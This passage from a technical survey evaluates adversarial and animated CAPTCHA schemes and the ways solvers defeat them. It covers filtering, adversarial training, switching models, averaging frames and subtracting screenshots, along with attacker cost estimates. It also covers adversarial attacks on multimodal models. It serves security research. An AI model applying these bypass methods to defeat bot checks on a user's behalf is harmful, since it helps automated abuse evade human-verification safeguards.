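Tᵢⱼ moves the picture by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and the weights wᵢⱼ are largest for the smallest shifts. (The full formula also averages over rescaled copies.) Computing this directly would be slow. Shifts of up to three pixels each way already make 49 versions, and each needs its own gradient. But if the picture moves by two pixels, its gradient is likely to be nearly the same as before, only moved by two pixels as well. Averaging all those moved gradients is the same as blurring a single one:

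∇J̃ ≈ G ∗ ∇J,

where G is the bell-shaped pattern of weights and ∗ stands for blurring with it. One gradient calculation then does the work of 49. Blurring also removes the fastest pixel-to-pixel changes from the gradient. Those are the parts of a perturbation that resizing would destroy first, so the method should help there too.

Older attacks show why the averaging matters. When Shao and colleagues used the network ResNet50 as the surrogate, every method they tried reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 0%. But another network, DenseNet169, still read 42% to 70% of the characters perturbed by three older methods, compared with 5% of those perturbed by the new one.

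They also switched the two stages off in turn. The table gives the share of single characters that each solver read.

| Solver | Neither stage | Ghost letter only | Perturbation only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 88.2% | 32.7% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| AlexNet | 88.6% | 26.6% | 16.1% | 8.1% |
| VGG19 | 82.6% | 30.5% | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| DenseNet169 | 96.6% | 19.4% | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 98.7% | 19.9% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
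| ResNet50 (the surrogate) | 98.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The computed perturbation lowers the solvers' accuracy more than the ghost letter does, but the ghost letter also lowers it substantially and needs no gradient or surrogate model. Part of the drop may come from unfamiliarity, since these solvers were trained on characters without ghosts. In the last row, where the perturbation is switched off, ResNet50 read almost none of the characters while the other solvers read a fifth to a third. This is puzzling because, without the perturbation, nothing targets ResNet50 specifically. The paper doesn't explain this result, and it casts doubt on exactly how much of the drop comes from each stage.

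According to the abstract, solvers succeed less than once in a million tries, which is true of six-character puzzles. With four characters, the published rate for AlexNet is 24 in a million, which would still be negligible. But the four-character rates match the single-character rates raised to the fourth power. AlexNet read 7.01% of single characters, and 0.0701 to the fourth power gives the published number. This calculation assumes that success on one character is independent of success on the others. If all the characters in a puzzle share a background, a solver that copes with that background will tend to read all of them, and the real rate will be higher.

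Long strings also magnify any improvement in a solver's per-character accuracy. A solver that reads 7% of characters correctly passes a four-character puzzle about once in 42,000 attempts. At 50% accuracy it passes one in 16, and at 90% it passes about two in three.

Shao and colleagues also tested two commercial text-reading services, from Baidu and Huawei. Both did badly on the perturbed characters, but they read only 19% and 4% of the clean ones, so their failure is not evidence that the perturbation works.

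Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk solved 91.25% of 400 four-character puzzles, taking 8.5 seconds on average. Shao and colleagues compare this with 89.8% and 7.5 seconds for ordinary CAPTCHAs in an earlier study. Different people solved different puzzles in the two studies, so a small added difficulty for people could easily have gone unnoticed. The worst character was "l", which people read correctly only 81.25% of the time and mostly mistook for "i", but a designer can leave it out.

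The scheme was not tested against any multimodal model either. The neural networks in the test were small by today's standards and were trained on 2,750 examples.

### advCAPTCHA on a live platform

The schemes described so far were tested against solvers chosen by their own designers. In *Text Captcha Is Dead?*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2020) deployed adversarial text CAPTCHAs against real attackers on an online platform with close to a billion users. They objected that earlier schemes either required advance knowledge of the solving model or could not adapt when attackers changed it.

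advCAPTCHA learns about attackers' solvers from the answers they submit. The platform already had a risk-analysis system that flagged visitors who behaved like bots. The platform gave those visitors perturbed puzzles and kept their answers. Each answer shows how the attacker's solver reads one perturbed picture, so collecting answers amounts to querying a model that the designers can't otherwise access. The designers can use the answers to refine their surrogate model, recompute the perturbations against it and serve new puzzles. If the attacker installs a better solver, the answers change and the designers can adjust again.

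This weakens the other schemes' assumption that the designer has to commit to a perturbation without ever seeing the solver. It also spares most people the extra noise, as long as the risk analysis seldom flags human visitors. But the perturbation depends on a separate bot-detection system, so an attacker who passes for a normal visitor never receives a perturbed puzzle. An attacker who suspects the scheme is in use could also submit wrong answers deliberately, failing some attempts but making the designers' information about the solver unreliable.

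Shi and colleagues report that the perturbed puzzles significantly reduced the attackers' success rate. However, Shao and colleagues, who were presenting a rival scheme, point out that solvers in the study still recognised more than 30% of the puzzles. At that rate, an attacker who can easily retry still gets through.

Figures from live use are also harder to interpret than laboratory ones. Outsiders cannot check which flagged visitors were really bots, and some may have forwarded the puzzles to paid workers, whom perturbations are not meant to stop. The deployment is still valuable evidence because the attackers had money at stake and could react. But the attacks date from 2020 or earlier, when solvers had to learn a particular style of text from examples and multimodal models that read unfamiliar pictures on request were not yet for sale.

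### Cleaner noise in 2026

In *Cleaner Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (AAMAS, May 2026), Litman and Hajaj return to photographs and the DeepCAPTCHA method. To fool newer networks, that method can need so much noise that people would find the picture unpleasant or hard to recognise. Litman and Hajaj change how the noise spreads over the picture and how the decoy class is chosen.

The gradient-sign method moves every pixel by the same amount, whether that pixel matters a lot or hardly at all. Litman and Hajaj keep the differences. They divide the gradient by its largest entry, which gives a pattern N with values between −1 and 1, and compute

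x' = x − ( ε · N + εₛ · (sign(N) − N) ).

The first term concentrates the noise on the pixels that matter most. Used alone, this noise looked cleaner, but a median filter removed it more easily, so the second term adds some noise back to the remaining pixels. If εₛ is zero, only the concentrated noise remains, and if εₛ equals ε, the N terms cancel and the formula reduces to the old sign method.

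The choice of decoy makes an even bigger difference in their main example. The generator needed 175 steps and a noise setting of 0.145 to make a network classify a Shetland sheepdog as a sea lion, but only 76 steps and a setting of 0.025 to make it classify the dog as a hognose snake. DeepCAPTCHA picks the decoy at random. Litman and Hajaj try two other rules. One lists the classes that a network most often confuses with the true class and picks the tenth. The other ranks the network's guesses for the individual photograph and picks one a fixed number of places below the top.

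The tests covered six image classifiers: two MobileNets, two EfficientNets, ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. On EfficientNet-B4, the average Euclidean norm of the noise was 67.7 with the sign method and a random decoy. The new noise formula reduced it to 47.2, and adding the confusion table reduced it to 35.4. The number of steps fell from 6.6 to 3.3. Results on the other five models improved in the same direction, although the decoy's rank predicted the number of steps less reliably on the vision transformer.

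These results show what it takes to fool a known model. Litman and Hajaj did not test a multimodal model, and they did not test whether a perturbation computed on one of the six classifiers would fool another. The main uncertainty for a CAPTCHA, whether the noise would fool an unknown model, therefore remains. Concentrating the noise on the pixels that matter most to one network could even make it transfer worse, if other networks depend on other pixels.

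They did not run a trial with people either. They infer from the lower amount of noise that people can solve the puzzles.

Osadchy and colleagues had already noticed that the one-step method often produced a wrong label close in meaning to the right one, such as a mobile phone for a hand-held computer. They worried that this would harm usability and perhaps security, and partly for that reason they had the generator aim for a chosen class. In the confusion table of Litman and Hajaj, the tenth entry for the great white shark is the stingray. A solver that labels the shark a stingray will still click the right picture if it is the only fish shown. A decoy more distant in meaning requires more noise but gives more protection, and the number of steps to a wrong label does not capture this difference.

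In the most recent work on the method, researchers made perturbations less visible and less computationally demanding, but did not test them on the solvers that matter most in 2026. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in their survey of protective perturbations, from privacy filters to CAPTCHAs. Developers mostly test them against attackers who adapt little or not at all, and evidence from outside controlled benchmarks is scarce.

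### Illusions in place of computed noise

*IllusionCAPTCHA* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the small computed perturbation with a large, visible distortion. An image generator blends a hidden word or object into a picture of something else, so that, for example, the hills and trees of a landscape also form letters. People tend to notice the hidden content when they look at the picture as a whole. The visitor must pick the right description from several options, and the designers write the wrong options so that a model that describes only the scene will pick one.

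Unlike the earlier schemes, this one was tested against multimodal models. Ding and colleagues report that it deceived them every time, while 86.95% of people, which corresponds to 20 out of 23, passed on the first attempt. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 68% and 95%, so the result doesn't show whether people find the puzzle easier than DeepCAPTCHA.

The models solved none of the multiple-choice puzzles, which is worse than chance, since a program that picks options at random gets some right. The models must be consistently picking the decoys. An attacker who knows the scheme could tell the model to reject any option that merely describes the scene, which might raise its success rate considerably without improving how well it perceives the image.

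The test also used models from 2024, including GPT-4o, so their failures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Software can also access everything the illusion depends on. The secret shape lies in the broad pattern of light and dark, which stands out when the picture is shrunk until the fine detail disappears. A person can get the same effect by squinting, and an agent that runs code can shrink the picture with one line.

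## How solvers filter out or learn past static perturbations

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the solver to counter it. Against an adversarial CAPTCHA, the attacker has four main options: filter the picture, train the solver on perturbed puzzles, use a generative model to redraw the picture without the perturbation, or switch to a model that the designer did not use to compute the perturbation. Designers have tested filtering and training against their own schemes, and the solver's accuracy recovered anywhere from not at all to almost completely.

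### Filtering the picture

A filter replaces each pixel with a value computed from the pixels around it. If the designer brightens a single pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a filter that averages blocks of three by three pixels leaves that pixel only about 0.03 brighter than before, while a letter stroke five pixels wide keeps its core. Filtering also removes detail from the picture. Xu and colleagues point out that a larger block removes more of the perturbation but can make the picture unreadable for both models and people.

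Solvers can use a harsher clean-up on text, binarisation, which turns each pixel black or white, whichever is nearer. If the original picture is purely black and white and the noise changes each pixel by less than half the brightness range, binarisation restores the original exactly.

Shi and colleagues, who designed aCAPTCHA, measured these effects before they moved their noise from the pixels to the Fourier transform. They perturbed four-digit strings with four standard methods, then applied each of nine filters, with and without binarisation, and tested the results on LeNet, a neural network that recognised 95.9% of clean strings.

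| Perturbation method | No clean-up | Binarisation only | Best clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the most influential pixels one by one | 0% | 13.9% | 69.0% |
| Change as few pixels as possible | 0% | 1.4% | 32.7% |
| Keep the Euclidean norm small | 0% | 73.5% | 78.3% |
| Keep the maximum norm small | 0% | 83.3% | 94.2% |

Binarisation undid most of the damage when the perturbation consisted of many small changes. It was much less effective against a few large changes, probably because these push a pixel past the midpoint and binarisation then makes the error permanent. With the best clean-up, LeNet recognised strings whose perturbation had a small maximum norm almost as well as clean ones.

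A designer can include a filter in the gradient calculation so that the perturbation survives it. But Shi and colleagues found that the noise needed to survive both filtering and binarisation is so heavy that people can no longer read the text. They therefore used Fourier noise, which alters the edges of the characters and is harder to undo.

Against this noise, results depended heavily on the choice of filter. The solver that recovered to 38.5% with a smoothing filter stayed below 0.5% with Gaussian blur and below 0.1% with a median filter. An attacker can try every filter, so the best score matters more than the average. Shi and colleagues trained their solvers on unfiltered strings. Because filters also change clean characters, an attacker who trained on filtered strings would probably do better.

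Filters helped less with photographs, where binarisation destroys useful colour and shading. In the best case, a smoothing filter raised the accuracy of the ResNet50 network on perturbed photographs from 26.2% to 33.1%, compared with 63.8% on clean ones.

Shao and colleagues tried 15 filters on their ghost-letter puzzles. Gaussian blur helped the network DenseNet169 most, raising its accuracy on single characters from 6.3% to 17.7%. If success on each character is independent, its chance of solving a four-character puzzle rises from about one in 65,000 to one in 1,000. That is still low, but the filter needed no training or labelled data. Filters that emphasise edges often lowered accuracy to 1.85%, about what guessing among the 55 characters in use would score.

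### Training on perturbed puzzles

An attacker who trains a solver on perturbed puzzles doesn't need to work out which part of each picture is the perturbation. The standard version of this, adversarial training, looks for network parameters θ that minimise

E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss and the maximum runs over every perturbation δ within the size limit. Whenever the network improves, the training program computes a new perturbation against the improved network. The network therefore has to resist an opponent that keeps adapting to it.

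A CAPTCHA solver has an easier task. The generator, A, does not have access to the solver's parameters, so the attacker only needs to minimise

E[ L(θ, A(x), y) ],

the average loss on pictures from that generator. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, make the same point about face cloaks, which are perturbations that people add to photographs of themselves before posting them online.

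Xu and colleagues warn that this training can slightly lower accuracy on clean pictures, but that hardly matters to an attacker whose solver only receives perturbed ones. Getting labelled data is a bigger problem. Unless the generator's code is public, as aCAPTCHA's is, the attacker has to collect puzzles from the site and pay people to label them.

Shi and colleagues tested adversarial training on their Fourier-based puzzles. They computed the test perturbations on a network called MaxoutNet, used LeNet as the solver, and applied binarisation in every test. Without adversarial training, LeNet solved none of the puzzles. After training on perturbations computed on other networks, it solved 21% to 28%, depending on the perturbation method. When the training set also included perturbations computed on MaxoutNet, it solved 39% to 49%. LeNet's accuracy on clean strings rose from 95.9% to 97.1%.

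They also tried two other defences from research on adversarial examples. In defensive distillation, a second network learns from the first network's probabilities instead of plain labels. This raised LeNet's success rate to at most 6.8%. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, raised it to at most 12.2%.

Shi and colleagues conclude that their puzzles are resilient, partly because an attacker would struggle to identify the designer's network and method. But in both training tests the attacker had the perturbation methods, and only the network was secret. Von Ahn and colleagues' standard allows no such secret, so the relevant success rate is 39% to 49%. At 49%, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds about 86% of the time, and at 28% this happens about 63% of the time. In a trial with 125 volunteers, people solved 88.0% of the perturbed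 four-digit puzzles and 92.8% of the clean ones. The solver does much worse than people, but it passes often enough to be useful to a spammer.

There is no comparable result for aCAPTCHA's photographs. Shi and colleagues skipped the test because training on a large photograph collection requires a lot of computation. They expected photographs to be more secure than text, but that expectation is untested against a solver trained on the perturbations.

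Shao and colleagues report much lower scores after adversarial training. AlexNet recognized 17.7% of single characters, and the other four networks recognized between 2.2% and 4.4%. However, the attacker's training pictures contained one-step gradient noise but not the ghost letters or the other changes that the generator makes. The noise also seems to have been weaker, changing a pixel by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, while the generator could change it by about 25. Half of the pictures in each training batch were perturbed, but the weighting gave them only 23% of the total loss. Shao and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difference between the two kinds of perturbation. Their result therefore shows that generic adversarial training fails, but not that their puzzles are hard to learn.

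In a test closer to a realistic attack, they labelled 1,000 of their own puzzle characters by hand, trained six networks on them, and tested the networks on characters with four new backgrounds. ResNet50 had the highest average accuracy, at 10.9%, followed by LeNet at 7.2%. The other four scored close to the 1.8% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied a lot by background, and LeNet's ranged from zero to 21.6%.

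Shao and colleagues give no scores for new characters on the old backgrounds, so it is hard to tell how much of this failure came from the change of background. Each network was trained on 1,000 examples of 55 characters, only about 18 per character, and four of the six got every training example right, which suggests they may have memorised them. VGG19 got only 1.85% of its training examples right, so it had learned nothing, and its test score is no evidence that the puzzles are secure.

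The labels are also cheap. Wang and colleagues cite prices of 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle for human solving, so 1,000 answers would cost $5 to $20. An attacker could easily afford ten times as many.

Xu and colleagues describe an attack by an outside team, Na and colleagues, that reduces the labelling further. When the site rejects the solver's answer, people label several recent puzzles, and the solver trains on those before continuing. The attacker needs people to label puzzles mainly when the solver is failing, and can keep accepted answers as verified labels without human labelling. The survey gives no success rates for this attack, so it shows that the method is workable but not how well it performs. The scores above for aCAPTCHA and for Shao and colleagues' scheme come from the schemes' own designers, who chose which attacks to try and when to stop improving those attacks.

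### Redrawing the picture or switching models

A filter treats every kind of picture the same way, but a generative model trained on clean puzzles can use what it has learned about them to remove a perturbation. This is called purification. One approach adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses the model to remove both. The coarse shape of a letter survives the added noise, and the model fills in the fine detail from what it learned about clean letters.

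The attacker needs clean pictures in a similar style to train the model, but does not need to label them. Each attempt takes more computing than a filter does. The main risk is that the model changes what the picture shows. This matters more for text than for pictures of objects, because one altered stroke can turn an "l" into an "i", while a slightly altered dog is still recognizable. Purification should also work less well on large, visible distortions, such as ghost letters or deformed edges, because the noise needed to hide them could hide the real letter too. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues tried purification on their puzzles.

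Switching models is even simpler. The attacker needs no labels, and a better model may also improve accuracy. A perturbation computed on one model fools another only if both respond to similar patterns, so the attacker can look for a model that responds to different ones. In Shi and colleagues' tests on photographs, ResNet50 recognised at most 3.1% of the pictures when the designers had computed the noise on the VGG network, but between 10% and 21% when they had used NetInNet.

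Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested whether perturbations keep working as models improve. They used projected gradient descent to compute perturbations that would fool all four of a set of leading image classifiers from 2015. The perturbations also fooled other classifiers from that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

Switching to a newer model does not always help a solver resist perturbations, though. One of the 2026 attacks on commercial multimodal models succeeded more often on Claude 4.7 than on the older Claude 4.6. It probably fared better than the 2015 perturbations because its designers used recent surrogates, while the 2015 perturbations faced kinds of network developed after the researchers' chosen classifiers. Designers can therefore keep up to some extent by adding new surrogates, but the same perturbation then has to fool more models.

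### Committing first and updating later

A face cloak is a perturbation that someone adds to a photograph and cannot change after publishing it. Companies collect photographs from the web to train face recognisers. A cloak is meant to make the recogniser associate a person with false features, so that it fails to identify them in later, uncloaked photographs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two cloaking tools, Fawkes and LowKey, on over 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads.

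A recogniser that took no countermeasures misidentified people who had cloaked their photographs 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. But both cloaking tools were public, so the researchers could run them on other people's photographs and train the recogniser to treat the cloaked and original versions alike. After that, people who had cloaked their photographs were no harder to identify than the average person. The researchers also trained a detector that recognised cloaked photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, so it raised very few false alarms and missed very few cloaks.

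A company could also do nothing and wait for a better recogniser. An updated version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the recogniser used to compute its cloaks but failed against a newer one called MagFace. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP. New cloaks could still have fooled the CLIP-based recogniser but would not have protected photographs a company had already collected. When a person cloaked half of their photographs with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one, the error rate was only 6%, even on the recogniser that the new version was designed to fool.

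The tests may have favoured the recogniser, since they used curated photographs and only one person at a time cloaked their pictures. They also favoured the cloaks, for example by using photographs already cropped to the face and fixed in size, so the cloaks did not have to survive unknown processing. The argument about timing does not depend on these details, and it applies equally to artists who cloak their work against image generators, because the pictures can stay online for years while the models improve.

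A CAPTCHA designer is in a better position than someone who uses cloaks. A puzzle expires within minutes, so an attacker gains nothing by solving it later with a better model. The designer can also change the generator at any time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues distinguish cloaks from evasion, in which someone perturbs an image before an already trained model classifies it. They argue that evasion favours the person making the perturbation, because the model's owner has to commit to a defence first. Perturbing a CAPTCHA is a form of evasion, so their argument against cloaks does not directly apply.

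But to use this advantage, the designer needs to know how the solver behaves. They can buy access to commercial models and test each new perturbation on them, but with an attacker's privately trained solver they see only the answers it submits. The attacker sees every puzzle in full. Shao and colleagues report that solvers still recognised more than 30% of the puzzles even from advCAPTCHA, which learns from those answers.

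Attackers can also train a solver on expired puzzles, as long as the generator keeps making similar ones. Suppose that 1,000 labels at one cent each are enough to train a solver that passes 28% of the time. If each success is worth one cent and each attempt costs a hundredth of a cent, the attacker earns back the $10 spent on labels after about 3,700 attempts. With a hundred sessions running in parallel and ten seconds per attempt, that takes just over six minutes. Rate limits would lengthen this, but the attacker would still have plenty of time to profit if the designer updated the generator once a month.

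An update helps only if it makes the attacker's earlier training much less useful. Changing the backgrounds, as Shao and colleagues propose, is quick and leaves the letters readable. But the attacker can add each new set of puzzles to the training data, and a solver trained on many backgrounds is likely to depend less on any one of them. Larger changes to the perturbation might make the earlier training even less useful, but they take more work, and the designer has to check each time that people can still read the letters.

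Randomness could replace some of these updates. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that adding a secret random element to each user's cloak might prevent a recogniser from learning to ignore everyone's cloaks at once. They call the design of such a cloak an open problem, and add that it would still fail once better recognisers appeared. CAPTCHA puzzles expire, so attackers gain less by waiting for better recognisers, and von Ahn and colleagues' definition of a CAPTCHA allows random variation. But an attacker who collects enough puzzles can train on the whole range of variations, which must be narrow enough for people to read every puzzle.

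## Kinds of animated noise and how much each frame gives away

Once a puzzle moves, the solver receives dozens of pictures instead of one. How much that helps depends on what each frame reveals and what a program gains by combining frames. Four quite different designs go by the name of animated noise:

- Fresh noise over a still target: the letters stay in place, and new random speckle covers them in every frame.
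- A readable target that moves or deforms: most single frames show the letters, but they drift, bend or overlap.
- An adversarial perturbation of a video: the clip looks almost normal, but small computed changes mislead a video classifier.
- A motion-defined shape: the letters have the same random texture as their background and stand out only because they move differently.

Only a motion-defined shape can completely hide the answer from someone who sees a single frame, and only if the designer gets several details right.

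### Averaging away fresh noise

Komolov's *Screenshot & AI-Resistant Data Protection Using Temporal Integration* describes a web page that draws text and covers it with animated noise. A screenshot captures one scrambled frame, while a viewer's eye blends many frames together, which software can also do.

Suppose a pixel's brightness in frame t is s + eₜ, where s is the true brightness and eₜ is noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independent from frame to frame. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of N errors has variance Nσ². Averaging N frames leaves s unchanged and divides the summed error by N, so the error in the average has variance σ²/N and standard deviation σ/√N.

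If a letter is 5 grey levels darker than its background and the noise has a typical size of 50, the ratio of contrast to noise is 0.1 in one frame. Averaging 100 frames, which last a little over three seconds at 30 frames per second, reduces the noise to 5 and raises the ratio to 1. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the noise in the same way, so a 25-pixel piece of a letter reaches a ratio of 5 after 100 frames. A 900-pixel piece has a ratio of 3 in a single frame, so large letters may be readable without any averaging over time.

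Chia, Bandara and colleagues designed noise that cancels exactly (*Protecting Against Screenshots*, 2015). Their program adds n random patterns to a still picture, one per frame, chosen so that they sum to zero at every pixel. Five viewers read every character with up to 22 patterns, shown at about 64 frames per second. A full set of 22 lasts about a third of a second, and averaging its frames recovers the original picture without noise. The program varies n from one set to the next, but an attacker doesn't need to find where a set begins. In an average of N consecutive frames, only the incomplete sets at the two ends fail to cancel, so the error shrinks as 1/N, faster than the 1/√N for independent noise.

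Single frames also revealed a lot. The characters had a brightness of 0.25 on a background of 0.75, and with 22 patterns the noise averaged 0.31, so the difference between text and background was about 1.6 times the noise in every pixel. Lowering the contrast would hide the characters better but make them harder for people to read. When the background was only 1.5 times as bright as the text, viewers identified 78% of the characters and took 15.75 seconds, compared with 100% and 8.75 seconds for undistorted text. Chia and colleagues were trying to stop screenshots, and they concede that nobody can stop a determined person from recording the screen. persistent.info's *Screenshot-proof images via temporal dithering* (2012) had suggested a similar use of averaging for photo-messaging apps.

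Averaging also works when a moving cover hides the letters. In the comments on zikero's *Show HN*, a Hacker News post about text that vanishes in screenshots, one user recalls a friend's animated CAPTCHA in which scrolling bars uncovered the letters piece by piece. The user averaged all the frames and adjusted the contrast, and ordinary character recognition could then read the result.

### Readable frames as extra attempts

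If the letters are readable but keep moving, every frame gives the solver another chance to read them. Suppose a recogniser reads a letter correctly in 40% of frames and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other 25 letters. If each reading counts as a vote, then after 20 independent frames the right letter has about eight votes and each wrong one has about half a vote on average. The solver submits only the letter with the most votes. This counts as one attempt, so a limit on retries doesn't prevent it.

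If the recogniser reads a letter correctly in 10% of frames, it has an 88% chance of reading it correctly at least once in 20 frames. But the right letter then gets only about two votes, and some wrong letter will often match it by luck. With 200 frames, the right letter is expected to get 20 votes and each wrong letter about 7, so the right one usually gets the most votes.

Real frames are less independent than this, because neighbouring frames look alike and a recogniser tends to repeat its mistakes. However, the solver can choose which frames to use. In a video from NuCaptcha, a commercial scheme with drifting letters, a program can look for a frame where two overlapping letters have separated, which is impossible with a still picture.

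### Perturbations computed for video

A designer can also leave the video readable and try to mislead the model, as with a still picture, but then has to decide how to spread the changes over time.

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, concentrated adversarial perturbations in as few frames as possible. They attacked a network that names the action in a 40-frame clip, such as a baby crawling, and carries a memory from each frame to the next. Perturbing eight frames fooled the network every time, perturbing four fooled it 91.8% of the time, and perturbing one fooled it 59.7% of the time, because its memory carried the error into the later, clean frames. Perturbations transferred between networks with memory succeeded 82% to 97% of the time, while those transferred to a network that averages its results over the frames succeeded 67% to 77% of the time.

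Classifiers that process motion can still be fooled by changing a single frame. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) reports success rates of 99.5% to 100% from changing one frame of the input to I3D, a network that analyses space and time together. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (2018) tested attacks on classifiers that use optical flow, an estimate of how far and in what direction each part of an image moved between two frames. With one version of the attack, nearly 60% of the successful attacks changed only one frame.

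Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, used a flicker instead. They added the same colour offset to every pixel within each frame, so the flicker for a 90-frame clip took only 270 numbers. With offsets of up to 20% of the brightness range, one fixed flicker made I3D misclassify 93% of videos, while random flickers of the same strength caused errors on 32% to 48%. Flickers computed for one of three other networks worked on another of the three 56% to 75% of the time.

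These methods are poorly suited to a CAPTCHA. Subtracting each frame's average colour removes the flicker, except where a pixel had already reached black or white. If only one frame in 40 carries a perturbation, a solver can avoid it by reading any other frame. Reordering the frames can also help a solver. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that video perturbations stopped working when the frame order changed. Its defence rebuilds the clip from short runs of frames taken from slightly earlier or later, repeats this several times and combines the results.

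The designer also does not know which frames a multimodal model will sample. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, perturbed 30% of the frames and fooled four open models 32.65% of the time on average. When they copied each perturbation to the frames that followed it, the rate rose to 57.98%. As with the attacks on commercial models, these rates come from questions about ordinary scenes, not from reading letters. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) also attacks video-language models, by targeting the text they generate rather than a class label.

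### One frame of a motion-defined shape

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, give a compact recipe for motion-defined shapes, which they used to build the test set SpookyBench:

1. Draw the word or object as a mask, which marks each pixel as inside or outside the shape.
2. Fill two sheets, F and B, with random black and white.
3. In frame t, show F(x, y + vt) at each pixel inside the mask and B(x, y − vt) at each pixel outside it, where v is the speed.

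The two sheets slide in opposite directions while the mask stays still. In Ghost Font, dots similarly drift up inside the letters and down outside them, according to Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI* (2026).

Suppose every cell of both sheets is white with probability q, independently of the others, and no cell appears twice in a frame. A frame with w white and b black pixels then has the probability

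P(frame | mask) = qʷ(1 − q)ᵇ.

The mask does not appear on the right-hand side, so every possible shape is equally likely to produce that frame. By Bayes' rule, seeing the frame does not change the probability of any answer, so no recogniser can do better than guess from that frame.

With a second frame, a solver can shift one frame over the other and count the pixels that match. At the correct shift for the letters, every pixel that stays inside a letter matches. At 50% density, where half the pixels are white, a background pixel matches by chance half the time, so a 25-pixel patch of background matches completely with probability 2⁻²⁵, or about one in 34 million. A SpookyBench frame has 518,400 pixels, so a program that tests a patch around every pixel would find an average of about 0.015 false matches per shift.

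Unequal amounts of black and white weaken this test. At 10% white, two unrelated pixels match 82% of the time, and a 25-pixel patch of background matches completely about once in 140 tries. The solver then needs larger patches or more frames.

Sampling frames further apart does not necessarily remove the information that reveals the letters. If the background moves 30 pixels between two frames, shifting one frame by 30 pixels lines the backgrounds up again, except where the letters are. A model that samples one frame per second may therefore receive enough information to find the letters, even if it cannot make this comparison.

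Averaging fails here because both textures move, so a program has to align them before it compares them. Each pixel takes random values with the same mean and variance, whether it lies inside or outside the letter. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)*, Bleeker and Gotsch (2025) hid a number this way and let both the number and the background shift and change scale. GPT-5-Thinking wrote programs that computed the mean and variance over time, and it failed in all ten runs.

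That step is unnecessary if one texture stays still. In zikero's demonstration, the speckle scrolls inside the letters while the background does not move. Subtracting one screenshot from another turns the background black and leaves speckle only in the letters. One user reported that GPT-5, given three screenshots, read the word by running code. This is a single anecdote, but it is consistent with how subtraction exposes the letters. zikero later suggested making the background move as well.

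### Weak coherence and changing shapes

A designer can weaken the match by letting only some pixels follow the common motion. Coherence, c, is the fraction that do, while the rest take new random values in every frame. At 50% density, random pixels still match half the time, so at the correct shift a pixel in the letter matches with probability

c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2.

Over n independent comparisons, this gives cn/2 more matches than chance would. The number of chance matches has a standard deviation of √n/2, so the strength of the evidence is c√n standard deviations.

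When c is 0.1, a 25-pixel patch gives only 0.5 standard deviations of evidence from one pair of frames. Thirty pairs give 750 comparisons and 2.7 standard deviations, which about one background patch in 300 would reach by chance. If the shape changes after five pairs, the solver has only 125 comparisons before the patch may no longer belong to the letter. Those give 1.1 standard deviations, which about one background patch in eight would reach by chance.

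Shape-shifting therefore limits how long a solver can collect evidence about one shape. The solver can compensate by using more pixels, since a 150-pixel patch supplies 750 comparisons in five pairs. If it knows the font, it can test whole letters, and a 2,000-pixel letter gives 10,000 comparisons in the same five pairs, enough for a signal of 10 standard deviations. A smooth change is an even weaker defence, because a program can follow the shape and keep adding up the evidence.

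The limit also applies to people, who see the same frames and can't make every comparison a program can. Even when the shape stays the same, people need to see frames in fairly quick succession. In a test of three people by Upadhyay and colleagues, accuracy was 95.6% at 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10 and zero at 1. If the shape changes faster than people can combine what they see, they will fail as well.

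### Leaks in real animations

The single-frame proof assumes that pixels are independent, which is not true within large speckles. SpookyBench uses speckles up to three pixels wide, but its masks follow individual pixels, so the edge of a letter can cut through a speckle. In an uncut texture of three-pixel blocks, no mark is thinner than three pixels, so any thinner slivers trace the letter's outline, even in a still frame.

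The inside of the letter can leak as well. In such a texture, the colour changes between rows only at every third row. If the two sheets slide in opposite directions by one pixel per frame, these changes fall on different rows inside and outside the letter in two frames out of three, and a program can find them from any one of those frames. Single-pixel speckles avoid both leaks, as do larger blocks if the mask is made of whole blocks and the sheets move by whole blocks.

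Rescaling can have a similar effect. If a program enlarges one texture by 10% by repeating every tenth row and column, neighbouring pixels in it match about 54.5% of the time instead of 50%. Around 1,100 comparisons within a single frame are then enough to detect the difference at 3 standard deviations. Bleeker and Gotsch rescale the number and the background differently, so the resampling method affects the security of their test.

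Zooming out in a browser can expose a difference in brightness between the letters and the background. Several users in zikero's thread could read the word in a screenshot this way, and one measured brighter pixels in the letters. Shrinking a picture averages nearby pixels, which suppresses the speckle but keeps any difference in average brightness. If 55% of the pixels in the letters are white and 50% in the background, the average of 900 letter pixels is expected to be about 3 standard deviations above the background level. Results varied between browsers, so the cause may have been a rendering fault rather than the design.

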